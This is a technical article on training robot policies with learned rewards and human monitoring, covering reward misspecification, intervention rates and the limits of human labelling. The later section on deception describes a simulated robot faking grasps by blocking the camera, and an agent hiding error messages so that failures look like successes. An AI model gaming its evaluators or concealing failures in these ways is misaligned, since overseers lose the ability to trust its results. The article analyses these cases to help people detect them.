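The overall figure is a weighted average over the types of failure, and the weights are their shares of all failures. Wrong-object failures were 14.1% of rollouts and other failures 68.7%, so wrong-object failures made up 14.1 / 82.8, or 17%, of all failures. If x is the AUROC between successes and other failures, then

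0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × x

which gives x ≈ 0.91. Luo and colleagues measured 0.914 directly. Robometer was very good at recognising robots that had achieved little, and those made up most of the failures.

The average can hide even worse errors. With the same mix of failures, a reward that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would still have an overall AUROC of about 0.76. A team should therefore compute AUROC separately for each type of failure on its list.

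When Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", all of Robometer's scores fell sharply. But when they changed the instruction to ask for the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to robots that had opened the middle one. It could detect that a robot had opened a drawer, but not whether it was the right drawer. Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer to give no reward for videos of a different task, but Luo and colleagues argue that reward models also need examples of the same action on another object in the scene.

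### Which outcomes training makes more frequent

Training increased both successes and wrong-object failures, even though Robometer scored the failures slightly lower on average. This follows from the mathematics of training with a KL penalty.

Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces a rollout τ, and let r(τ) be the reward for it. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

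E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where E_π[r] is the mean reward under π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the mean, under π, of log(π/π₀), so the expression equals

−β E_π[log(π(τ) / (π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)))].

Now define a new policy by multiplying each rollout's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* turns the expression into

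β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore the starting policy with high-reward rollouts made more likely. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives this argument for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for whole trajectories.

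To find out what happens to a type of outcome c, add up the probabilities of its rollouts:

new share of c = old share of c × (mean of exp(r/β) within c) / (mean of exp(r/β) over all rollouts)

When β is large, the policy stays close to its starting point and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of c is then multiplied by approximately

1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all rollouts) / β.

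An outcome becomes more frequent when its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if success scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why training on human preferences can make language models more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs.

The overall mean score for the drawer task was 0.32. The last column uses the approximation with β = 2, an arbitrary value chosen for illustration.

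| Outcome | Share at the start | Mean Robometer score | Share after mild training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 20.0% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 63.9% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both score highly, and both replace other failures during training. In five runs from a second starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared rollouts from the same starting conditions before and after training. They found that 302 other failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures.

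Under stronger optimisation, exp(r/β) gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so an outcome's mean score matters less than whether it gets the highest scores. In a more restricted experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs that determined its movements. In one run optimised against Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 rollouts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. This is ordinary over-optimisation, and the falling success rate would have revealed it.

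### Outcomes that compete with each other

The overall mean is the right comparison only if a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. If training made it prefer one position, it would stack the cube there more often and the other cube less often, so stacks of the decoy would mainly replace stacks of the target.

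The same derivation works within a smaller group of rollouts, so the ratio of decoy stacks to target stacks should rise if decoy stacks have the higher mean reward.

Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. With a nearly red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted beforehand that training would increase wrong-object failures in this setup, but not with the two cubes swapped or in a third setup that mixed nearly red and blue decoys. Wrong-object failures rose from 20% to 69% in the first setup, fell from 18% to zero in the second, and did not increase in the third.

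### The check, step by step

A team can apply this rule before it trains anything:

1. Run the starting policy once from a fixed set of starting conditions and record every rollout.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. In simulation, code can do this from the positions of the objects. On a real robot, a person watches the videos and applies the written definitions.
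3. Score the same rollouts with the learned reward, using the camera view, frames and instruction that training will use.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with the mean reward of the rollouts they can replace. In the drawer task, that means all rollouts. In the stacking task, it means successful stacks of the target.

If the wrong-object failures have the higher mean, training on this reward will probably make them more frequent.

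The person in step 2 should label the videos without seeing the reward's scores. In Luo and colleagues' studies, a pass took between 120 and 512 rollouts. At half a minute per video, labelling 120 rollouts takes an hour, whereas labelling all 5,040 rollouts of a training run would take 42 hours. A person therefore labels only the videos for this check, and the learned reward scores the rollouts during training.

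Luo and colleagues also applied the check to the hardware videos. Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for its successes and 0.10 for all 120 rollouts. Only ten videos showed wrong-object failures, so 0.59 is a rough estimate, but the gap is large enough to be a concern.

The check gave the right answer in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. But the nine studies are not independent, because they cover only two tasks and reuse the same few policies and reward models. The restricted experiments with 24 noise inputs add some support. Across the drawer runs that used Robometer, the gap between an outcome's mean reward and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the change in wrong-object failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated with that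 change at only 0.10.

The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the Robometer runs on the drawer task, reweighting the starting policy's rollouts predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the actual rise averaged 10.2 points over eight runs. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while real training also creates new ones.

### What to do when the check fails

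The reward has to change, because training more gently doesn't solve the problem. In the runs from the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had already risen slightly by the first checkpoint and kept rising as success increased. Choosing an earlier checkpoint would have given up most of the improvement without removing the fault.

For training in simulation, Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no labels. After each rollout, they took the eight moments used for Robometer's input images, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered the images again. If the robot had opened the upper drawer when the instruction did not name it, the new images showed that drawer closed, and the robot appeared to have achieved nothing. Robometer then scored the new images as usual.

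On the starting policy's rollouts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. Training on the repaired reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true reward. In the stacking setup where wrong-object failures had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the drawer policies trained on the repaired reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

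Rendering the images again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by at least 1 mm.

A team training on a real robot can't move the objects back afterwards and render the scene again, but it could train a small success classifier on labelled rollouts. Luo and colleagues did this for the drawer task with 384 labels from the simulator. From the second starting policy, training on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. On hardware, people would have to supply the labels. They would probably have to do so more than once, because some of the 384 rollouts came from policies that earlier training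 had already changed.

### Failures that nobody has named

The check covers only failure types that the team has defined and that the starting policy sometimes produces. If the policy never opens the wrong drawer in 120 rollouts, there are no scores to compare. The team could stage a few wrong-object failures by steering the robot by hand, then score them with the reward. A high score would be a warning, although the derivation wouldn't predict how quickly the behaviour might emerge in training.

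*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to test a reward before training, without needing the true reward. The method uses pairs of better and worse trajectories to generate a series of policies that should improve step by step, then measures the rank correlation between this order and the one the reward gives. It assumes that the better trajectories come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward, and the experiments covered only grid worlds and a continuous-control task. An overall ranking could also hide a single type of failure, as the overall AUROC did for Robometer.

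The derivation applies to any group of rollouts, named or not, which suggests a way to look for failures that nobody thought of. Before training, the team can sort the failed rollouts by learned reward and watch the highest-scoring ones. If several fail in the same way, the team should add that failure to its list and run the comparison again.

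## Monitoring the run: what people watch and when they step in

Once the robot starts learning, its behaviour changes from one rollout to the next, and it can fail in ways that the tests before training missed.

Besides watching, the person monitoring a real robot labels how each rollout ended, puts the objects back, takes control when the robot gets stuck, pauses training when something looks wrong, and writes down why. In ReWiND, one person labelled successes and reset the scene. In other systems, the person also steers the robot, and the policy learns from those corrections.

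### HIL-SERL from start to finish

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such system, called HIL-SERL. It trains policies directly on physical robot arms while a person supervises. For most tasks the procedure is as follows:

1. The team picks cameras on the robot's wrist and beside the table, and crops the images to the part that matters.
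2. An operator steers the robot through the task and presses a button when it is complete. This takes about five minutes and gives roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. The team trains a *success classifier* on them, a small network that labels the current camera images as success or failure. The policy's reward is positive when the classifier reports success and zero otherwise.
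3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task.
4. Training starts, with two programs running at once. The *actor* runs the current policy on the robot. The *learner* updates the policy and regularly sends the actor a new version. Half of the learner's data comes from a store of human examples and half from a store of the robot's recent experience.
5. The operator watches and can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls the arm in three dimensions. The corrections go into both stores, while the policy's own steps go only into the second, so the learner sees each correction more often.
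6. After each rollout, a scripted motion or a person resets the scene.

Luo and colleagues intervened often at first and less as the policy improved. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeated long interventions that end in success, because the learner then overestimates how well the policy is doing, which can make training unstable.

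The table shows five of their tasks. The number of rollouts is a minimum, calculated by dividing the reported number of training steps by the longest rollout allowed.

| Task | Training time | Rollouts, at least | Reset by | Imitation baseline | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 320 | Script | 29% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 250 | Script | 46% | 100% |
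| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 h | 180 | Person | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 540 | Person | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 500 | Person | 8% | 100% |

Each success rate comes from 100 trials. A policy that succeeds in all 100 could still have a true success rate of about 97%, which is far better than the imitation baselines. The paper's headline training time of 1 to 2.5 hours excludes the timing belt task.

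The corrections mattered a lot on some tasks. When the robot trained without them but with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, though flipping the object still worked every time.

Luo and colleagues don't give a total for the hours people worked. An operator supervised the training, so the training time is a rough lower bound on that total, which would also include time spent on demonstrations, classifier data and the final trials. In the belt task, someone had to reset the belt at least 540 times in six hours, or once every 40 seconds on average. The robot moved for only about three of those hours.

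The Jenga task used no takeovers, since a person can't usefully correct a whip once it is moving. It also used no classifier. Instead, a person labelled the outcome of every rollout, giving about 500 labels in 75 minutes, or one every nine seconds.

Training continues "until the policy converges", but the procedure includes no stated test for convergence or rule for choosing among saved versions of the policy. This may have mattered little, because the success rate during training had plateaued at 100% by the end, which makes the last checkpoint a reasonable default. If a run plateaued at 70%, the operator would have to choose a checkpoint without guidance.

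### What the monitor needs

The monitor needs a clear view of the outcome. The memory-card task counts as a success only if the card is fully in its slot, and a card tilted in the gripper can fail to go in. The monitor should see the same images as the classifier, to judge what information it had, and a closer view that shows whether the card is fully in. If the monitor still can't tell, the label should be "unclear" instead of a guess.

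Besides a takeover device, the person monitoring the run should have a stop that cuts motion without relying on the training software, and should test that stop before every session. During a takeover in HIL-SERL, the operator's commands replace the policy's but still go through software to reach the arm. If that software hangs, the SpaceMouse may do nothing. *UniIntervene++* (2026) automates part of the operator's work but still keeps human override as an external safety layer.

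HIL-SERL also limits how hard the arm can push in tasks with contact. A low-level controller runs 1,000 times a second and caps the distance between the arm's current position and its target. The force grows with that distance, so the cap prevents hard collisions even when the policy explores with random actions. This protects the hardware, but it doesn't stop the robot from making mistakes that involve little force.

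A person who monitors a run and also resets a belt every 40 seconds has little time to label outcomes carefully or notice a slow change over the last hour. When resets are this frequent, a second person could do them, or the monitor could label the videos afterwards.

The person monitoring the run needs authority to pause training without asking anyone, and the person responsible for ending it must be reachable during the session. Otherwise the robot may keep training for hours on a reward that the monitor already knows is wrong.

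### A written rule for taking over

When people decide for themselves when to take over, they do so for different reasons. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, over 24 runs and about 200,000 steps in total. They also trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how valuable each state and action was.

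People took over when the robot had made little recent progress or had gone backwards, though its actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times. They were reacting to a stall, so when they took over depended on their patience. Their corrections were often worse than their own demonstrations, and the fully trained policy's actions in the same states had higher estimated value than the corrections.

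Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, wrote down a rule to make takeovers more consistent. They used it while training two kinds of robot arm on eight tasks:

1. In the first three to five rollouts, the operator completes the whole task.
2. After that, if the robot strays badly, the operator lets it explore until time runs out.
3. If it strays badly twice at the same point, the operator steps in earlier in the next rollout, where the mistake first began.
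4. After five failures in a row, the operator completes the whole task once more.

They hold back because correcting every minor mistake slowed training and made the policy rely too much on help. Fixed limits on the arm's position kept the exploration safe. Zhao and colleagues admit that an operator can't follow the rule strictly in practice, but they found it a valuable guideline.

This rule is for efficient learning, so a team needs to add a safety rule that overrides it, such as taking over whenever the gripper is about to crush something. The team should also log the reason for each takeover, because an intervention rate counts "stuck for ten seconds", "wrong object" and "about to hit the camera" equally, even though they are very different problems.

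The operator's skill also affects the results. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and an unskilled one 125. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy with each operator using HG-DAgger, which learns to imitate people's corrections. After an hour, the average success rate was 63%, but the lower end of the confidence range was only about 40%. Their own method, which relies less on imitation, was steadier at around 74%. Two runs with one operator each are too few to measure the effect of skill precisely. For their main comparisons, they used the same operator for every method on a task, and a team comparing runs should do the same.

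### Signals beside the video

Nobody can review every rollout closely, so the monitor also watches graphs. The most obvious one, the proxy reward, does not always track success. In CriticHack, it rose while the robot opened the wrong drawer more often, and for the balancing humanoid, it stayed flat while success varied widely between checkpoints.

The success classifier's output looks more like a true success rate, but the classifier is also a learned model. Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier with 95% precision in offline tests can still make many errors of both kinds once training starts. One reason is that it has many chances to be wrong. In their system, a rollout ends as soon as the classifier reports success. Suppose it wrongly reports success on one frame in a thousand, and that errors on different frames are independent. Over a 100-step rollout, the chance of at least one false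 success is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Errors on neighbouring frames are not really independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why accuracy on single images is a poor predictor of accuracy on whole rollouts. Zhao and colleagues had the operator correct wrong labels with a foot pedal during training and retrained the classifier on the corrections. The number of corrections is useful to plot, since a rise may mean the policy has found a new way to fool the classifier.

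*Episode length*, the number of steps before a rollout ends, usually falls as a policy improves. In HIL-SERL the average time to finish a task was 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 for the imitation baselines. But episode length also falls if the classifier ends rollouts too soon, or if a person takes over and finishes the task quickly. On the Jenga task every rollout ran to its full length, so episode length couldn't show whether the policy was improving.

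A single classifier error can make all these signals look better than they should. If the classifier reports a false success after 30 steps, the success rate goes up and the episode length goes down. The intervention rate also goes down, because the rollout ends before the operator would have lost patience and stepped in. The person monitoring the run can catch the error only by looking at the robot.

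### Why an intervention rate falls

The *intervention rate* is the share of steps in which a person controls the robot. Luo and colleagues calculate it for each rollout and average it over the last 20. In HIL-SERL it fell to zero, which they take as evidence that the policies were improving.

Papers calculate the share of steps under human control in different ways. *UniIntervene* (2026) divides all the human-controlled steps in its runs by all the robot's steps. Suppose a person controls 10 steps of a 20-step rollout and none of a 180-step rollout. This method gives a rate of 5%, while averaging the rates of the two rollouts gives 25%. A team should choose one definition before training. It should also count takeovers, because one long takeover and ten short ones can give the same rate.

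A falling rate doesn't have to mean a better policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues model takeovers with two probabilities, one for moments when the robot has stalled and one for all other moments. For simplicity, suppose that people never take over when the robot is making progress. The chance of a takeover at any moment is then

share of moments when the robot has stalled × chance that the person responds.

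If the robot stalls 40% of the time and the person steps in for half of those stalls, the intervention rate is 20%. If the rate falls to 10%, it is impossible to tell from the rate alone whether the robot is stalling half as often or the person has become more tolerant and now steps in for only a quarter of stalls.

Some of the decline in intervention rate may come from the instructions given to operators. The HIL-SERL procedure tells them to intervene less as success rises, and under Zhao and colleagues' rule, a rollout that goes badly wrong can have an intervention rate of zero because the operator is supposed to let it run. The rate can also fall because a machine has taken over part of the operator's job. *UniIntervene* reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, but it uses a learned agent to detect when the robot is stuck and help it recover. Its final success rate was also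 8.6% higher on average, so the policy did improve, but the drop in interventions doesn't measure by how much.

Even a real difference in intervention rate may not predict which policy will end up better. In the first ten minutes of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, HG-DAgger did better than the reinforcement-learning methods, with a similar or lower intervention rate. Later it became less reliable. On the task of hanging a decorative knot on a hook, its success rate dropped to 40%, while their own method reached 100%.

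Takeovers also make the success rate ambiguous. Suppose 9 of 20 rollouts succeed without help, 8 succeed after a takeover and 3 fail without one. Counting every success gives 85%. Zhao and colleagues count only successes without help, which gives 45%. The policy's true success rate over those rollouts is somewhere between the two, depending on how many of the eight it would have completed by itself, which nobody knows. The two figures get closer as takeovers become rarer, provided people still take over for the same reasons.

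The best remedy is to test the policy without human help. *ReF-HIL* (2026), another method that learns from human corrections, tests its final policies this way in separate trials. A team can also do this during training with short *hands-off blocks*, in which the actor runs one fixed version of the policy and the monitor intervenes only for safety. To check whether the monitor's tolerance has changed, a colleague can mix early and late videos, hide their dates, and ask the monitor to mark where they would have taken over. People also misjudge progress in other ways, and a logbook can't fully correct for them.

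### Asking people less often

Continuous supervision takes a lot of people's time, and some researchers have tried to do without it. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes GEAR, a system that leaves the robot to practise while people answer occasional questions over the internet. It needs no resets, because the robot alternates between trying to reach its goal and trying to return to the start.

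Each question shows a remote worker two states that the robot has reached and asks which is closer to the goal. A model learns a distance d for every state from the answers. If two states have distances d₁ and d₂, the model's probability that a person will call the first one closer is

exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)).

With distances of 1 and 2, this is 73%. The system then discards states that the current policy probably can't reach, based on how often similar journeys appear in its data. From the remaining states, it picks an intermediate target for the robot at random, favouring those with a low distance. This makes the system less sensitive to wrong answers than always picking the closest state would.

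The system worked on two real robots. A wheeled TurtleBot learned to cross a living room with 453 comparisons from 40 people over eight hours. A Franka arm learned to push a bowl with 200 comparisons from 22 people in one hour. Each robot also started with about ten demonstrations. If a comparison takes ten seconds, the TurtleBot's comparisons took about 75 minutes of human work over the eight hours.

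That is much less than HIL-SERL requires, but the people have a different job, which is to help the robot decide where to explore. Each comparison shows which of two states is closer to the goal, but both could be failures. Comparisons therefore don't give a success rate and can't replace the labels a team needs to compare checkpoints. A remote worker who answers minutes later also can't stop a collision, and Balsells and colleagues list unsafe exploration as a limitation. The robots also learned from estimates of object positions, which came from a vision system that took considerable tuning.

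Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, propose SPARQ, a method that asks a human for help only when progress has clearly worsened or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. SPARQ limits the total number of queries and has a waiting period after each one.

They tested it on a simulated arm that picks up a cube, with a program, or *oracle*, standing in for the human.

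| When the robot asks | Success rate | Share of query budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ matched constant querying with half the queries, but random querying did just as well with slightly fewer than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika think this is because the task is so simple that help is useful at almost any time. They argue that SPARQ spreads its queries more evenly and should have an advantage on harder tasks, but this experiment can't show that. The queries were also answered by an oracle, which, unlike a person, never gets tired, answers late or makes a mistake.

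SPARQ is harder to use without a true reward because it has to know whether the robot is making progress. In the simulation, it could use the robot's distance from the cube, but on a real robot that signal would often come from a learned reward. With a reward like the one in CriticHack, a rule that waits for progress to stall might never call anyone.

Random checks don't depend on the reward being right, so they are probably the better default for monitoring, with extra checks when progress stalls. Muraleedharan and Anamika also suggest that queries could stop once success stays above a threshold. That may be sensible when the queries are meant to help the robot learn, but a monitor should keep checking as long as the policy is changing, including when a robot is still learning after deployment.

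### How many videos to watch

A monitor who watches only a sample of rollouts will miss some kinds of failure. If a failure occurs in a share p of rollouts and the monitor watches n videos chosen at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs in 5% of rollouts, a monitor who watches ten videos has a 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, chance of seeing it at least once. A 90% chance requires at least log(0.1) / log(0.95) videos, which rounds up to 45. Watching them takes less than eight minutes if each rollout lasts ten seconds, as the longest memory-card rollouts did.

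Ten videos without a failure are weak evidence, because a failure that occurs in a quarter of rollouts would still be absent from ten videos about 6% of the time.

The monitor can find failures with fewer videos by sampling where failures are likely to be. Suppose that the classifier labels half of all rollouts as successes, and that this half includes every wrong-object failure because the classifier doesn't distinguish between the objects. If wrong-object failures make up 5% of all rollouts, they make up 10% of the reported successes, and watching 22 videos from that group gives a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Some videos should still come from all rollouts, in case the assumption about where the failures are is wrong.

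Seeing a failure once doesn't show that it is becoming more common, so the monitor needs to count failures in each batch of videos. If a failure occurs in 5% of rollouts, a batch of 45 videos will show it about twice on average. It would appear six or more times by chance in only about 2% of batches, so six is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But if the rate had tripled to 15%, the count would reach six only about 69% of the time. A smaller rise will often go unnoticed until the monitor has watched several batches.

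This all assumes the videos come from a single policy. If the robot updates its policy after every rollout, 45 videos show 45 slightly different policies, and the count describes an average over that stretch of training. That average is good enough for noticing a trend, but judging one checkpoint requires a hands-off block.

### A monitoring schedule

For a run of a few hours with short rollouts, a team could start with the following schedule. The numbers are suggestions that the team should adjust before training.

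- **Before the first rollout:** test the stop, check the camera views, and show the classifier a few staged successes and failures. Run ten hands-off rollouts of the starting policy for comparison.
- **During every rollout:** stay within reach of the stop. Record whether the robot succeeded alone, succeeded with help or failed, which failure it was, and the reason for any takeover.
- **Every 30 minutes:** save a checkpoint and run it for ten hands-off rollouts from the same set of starting positions. With ten seconds for each rollout and ten for each reset, this takes under four minutes.
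- **Every hour:** watch 45 randomly chosen videos from that hour and count each type of failure on the list.

The monitor then decides what to do:

| What the monitor finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| A person or the equipment is at risk, or the stop or a camera has failed | Stop the robot at once and resume only after fixing the cause |
| The monitor disagrees with the classifier on more than two of the last 20 rollouts | Pause, correct the labels and retrain the classifier |
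| A listed failure that used to occur in 5% of rollouts appears six or more times in 45 videos | Pause and test the reward again |
| A serious failure appears that is not on the list | Pause, add it to the list and look for it in earlier videos |
| Hands-off success is at least three rollouts below the best block, twice in a row | Pause, keep the earlier candidates and look for the cause |
| Hands-off success equals or beats the best block so far, with no rise in listed failures | Set the checkpoint aside as a candidate and continue |
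| None of the above | Continue until the planned budget runs out |

Ten rollouts are too few to rank good checkpoints. A policy that succeeds ten times out of ten could have a true success rate of 75%, and one that succeeds eight times could be just as good. The team should therefore keep every candidate, not just the latest. If it plans further training, it should also keep an early checkpoint with good coverage.

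## Where human judgement of progress fails

Every decision in that schedule depends on a person correctly recording what the robot did. A person who labels rollouts works like a measuring instrument, with errors that a team can estimate. Let m be the share of real successes that the person records as failures, and f the share of real failures that they record as successes. If a policy's true success rate is s, the recorded rate is on average

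s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f.

If human judges mark 5% of successes as failures and 5% of failures as successes, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time gets a recorded rate of 77%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time gets 41%. The gap shrinks from 40 to 36 percentage points, but the better policy still ranks first. Errors of this size do little harm as long as the error rates are the same for every checkpoint.

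A person can rank two checkpoints in the wrong order if they misjudge one more often than the other. Suppose checkpoint A succeeds 70% of the time and checkpoint B 60%, and the person marks 5% of each checkpoint's successes as failures. If they also mark 5% of A's failures as successes, but 30% of B's, A's recorded success rate is 68% and B's is 69%. The person might miss more of B's failures because they happen where the camera can't see, because the person was less alert by the time B ran, or because they expected B to do better.

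### What the camera hides

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots without giving them the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. A reward model learned from their choices, and the policy trained on its output.

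One of these robots was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it "only appeared to be grasping it", according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of the project co-written by Christiano. Training can produce this behaviour without anyone programming it. If people prefer clips in which the hand seems to be around the object, training makes such clips more common, whether or not the hand is touching anything.

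People watching through a single camera can easily mistake a robot hand 10 cm in front of an object for one holding it, because every point along a line of sight lands on the same spot in the image. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. OpenAI reports that this addressed the problem, but gives no figures for how often people were fooled before or after.

On a real robot, the obvious remedy is a second camera, but how much it helps depends on its position. If the two cameras' lines of sight meet at an angle θ, a gap g that is invisible to the first camera appears to the second as roughly g sin θ. A 10 cm gap looks like 5 cm at 30 degrees and the full 10 cm at a right angle, but a second camera right next to the first would show almost none of it.

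Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested a second view on a low-cost SO-101 arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. A fixed camera faced the table and another sat on the gripper. In the wrist camera's images, a simple program detected the ball between the gripper's jaws in 462 of 463 successful rollouts, and in none of the 282 in which the arm never started moving. That agreement is partly circular, because Cowling had already used the recordings to correct the success labels. Still, the wrist view shows whether the gripper missed the ball or the ball slipped out, which the operator's label of "grasp failure" didn't record.

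### How training can reward the appearance of success

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when people judge behaviour they can only partly see. The person sees an observation o, such as a video or a log, and has a belief B(τ | o) about which rollout τ produced it. If G(τ) is the rollout's real value, the value they assign to what they saw is the average over everything they think may have happened:

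G_obs = sum over τ of B(τ | o) × G(τ).

Lang and colleagues show that ordinary training on human preferences learns G_obs instead of G when comparisons are unlimited and observations contain no randomness. The best policy under this reward is the one that looks best to the person.

In the paper's example, a software agent installs one package and then tries to install a second, while the person sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so the log of a failed second installation looks the same as the log of an agent that stopped after the first. In the table, the person thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log hides a failure, and hiding a failure carries an extra penalty of 5.

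| What happened | Real value | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Both packages installed | 11 | 11 |
| Second installation failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Second installation failed, error hidden | −9 | −1 |
| Agent stopped after the first package | 1 | −1 |

The −1 is 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1. If the second installation works half the time, an agent that shows its errors has an average value of 3.5, and the person's estimate is also 3.5. An agent that hides its errors has an average value of only 1, but the person estimates it at 5, so training favours hiding errors.

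In this example, more suspicion fixes the problem. Once the person thinks a hidden failure is more than 50% likely, hiding errors looks worse than showing them. More suspicion doesn't help with the robot hand. Suppose holding the object earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. One policy grasps the object in 60% of rollouts and visibly fails in the rest, while another fakes a grasp every time. If the person believes an apparent grasp is real with probability b, the first policy appears to earn 0.6b on average and the second appears to earn b. The faking policy therefore scores higher for any b above zero, because doubt lowers both scores by the same factor. The person needs an observation that distinguishes real grasps from fake ones, such as a second camera view or the object leaving the table.

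Lang and colleagues also prove that if the policy that looks best isn't really the best, it has at least one of two faults compared with the best one. In *deceptive inflation*, the person overestimates it more, which makes it look better. In *overjustification*, the person underestimates it less, but it actually performs worse, for example because it spends effort on making its successes visible.

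The argument also works for someone choosing from a list of saved checkpoints. A checkpoint's apparent performance minus its true performance equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If someone prefers X to a better checkpoint Y, this difference must be larger for X, because X looks better but is worse. X must therefore be overestimated more than Y, underestimated less, or both. For example, a checkpoint that puts every cup down in full view might be chosen over a better one that puts some down behind its own arm, because a cautious person doesn't count successes they can't see.

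As one remedy, Lang and colleagues included the person's limited view in the calculation that learns the reward. In four small tests with a simulated person, this found the truly best policy three times, though they attribute one of those to luck. Ordinary training never found it. The method also requires knowing exactly what the person believes after each observation, which robotics teams are unlikely to know.

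Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many easy judgements from partial views with a few that take more effort and use full information. A robotics team could do this by labelling every rollout from video and checking the object by hand after every tenth one. The hand checks have to cover every checkpoint under comparison, since f may be low for one and high for another. These checks are a sensible precaution, but Lang and colleagues did not test them on robots. For some tasks, a measurement can replace the visual judgement, as with the drawer in CriticHack.

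### Attention during a long run

A person can also miss a failure in plain sight. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, when they found that radar operators became less likely to notice rare signals over time, a decline they call the *vigilance decrement*. *Underload on the Road*, a paper on partly automated driving, cites experiments in which most of the decline came in the first 15 minutes and performance levelled off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, whose subjects included air traffic controllers, cites a study in which target detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

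Another problem is that people supervising a machine may have nothing to do for long periods. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, had twelve people watch a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each change it made was correct. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. After longer waits, people reacted more slowly and looked around the display less. They gave no response in about 10% of all trials.

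An experiment with simulated drones is closer to supervising robots. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) ran four-hour sessions in which the system needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time.

However, distraction didn't always lead to poor results. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The runner-up, who scored 1% below the winner, switched attention periodically and looked back often enough to help when needed. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, an MIT master's thesis, also found that attention fell during a long mission but low workload didn't necessarily reduce performance.

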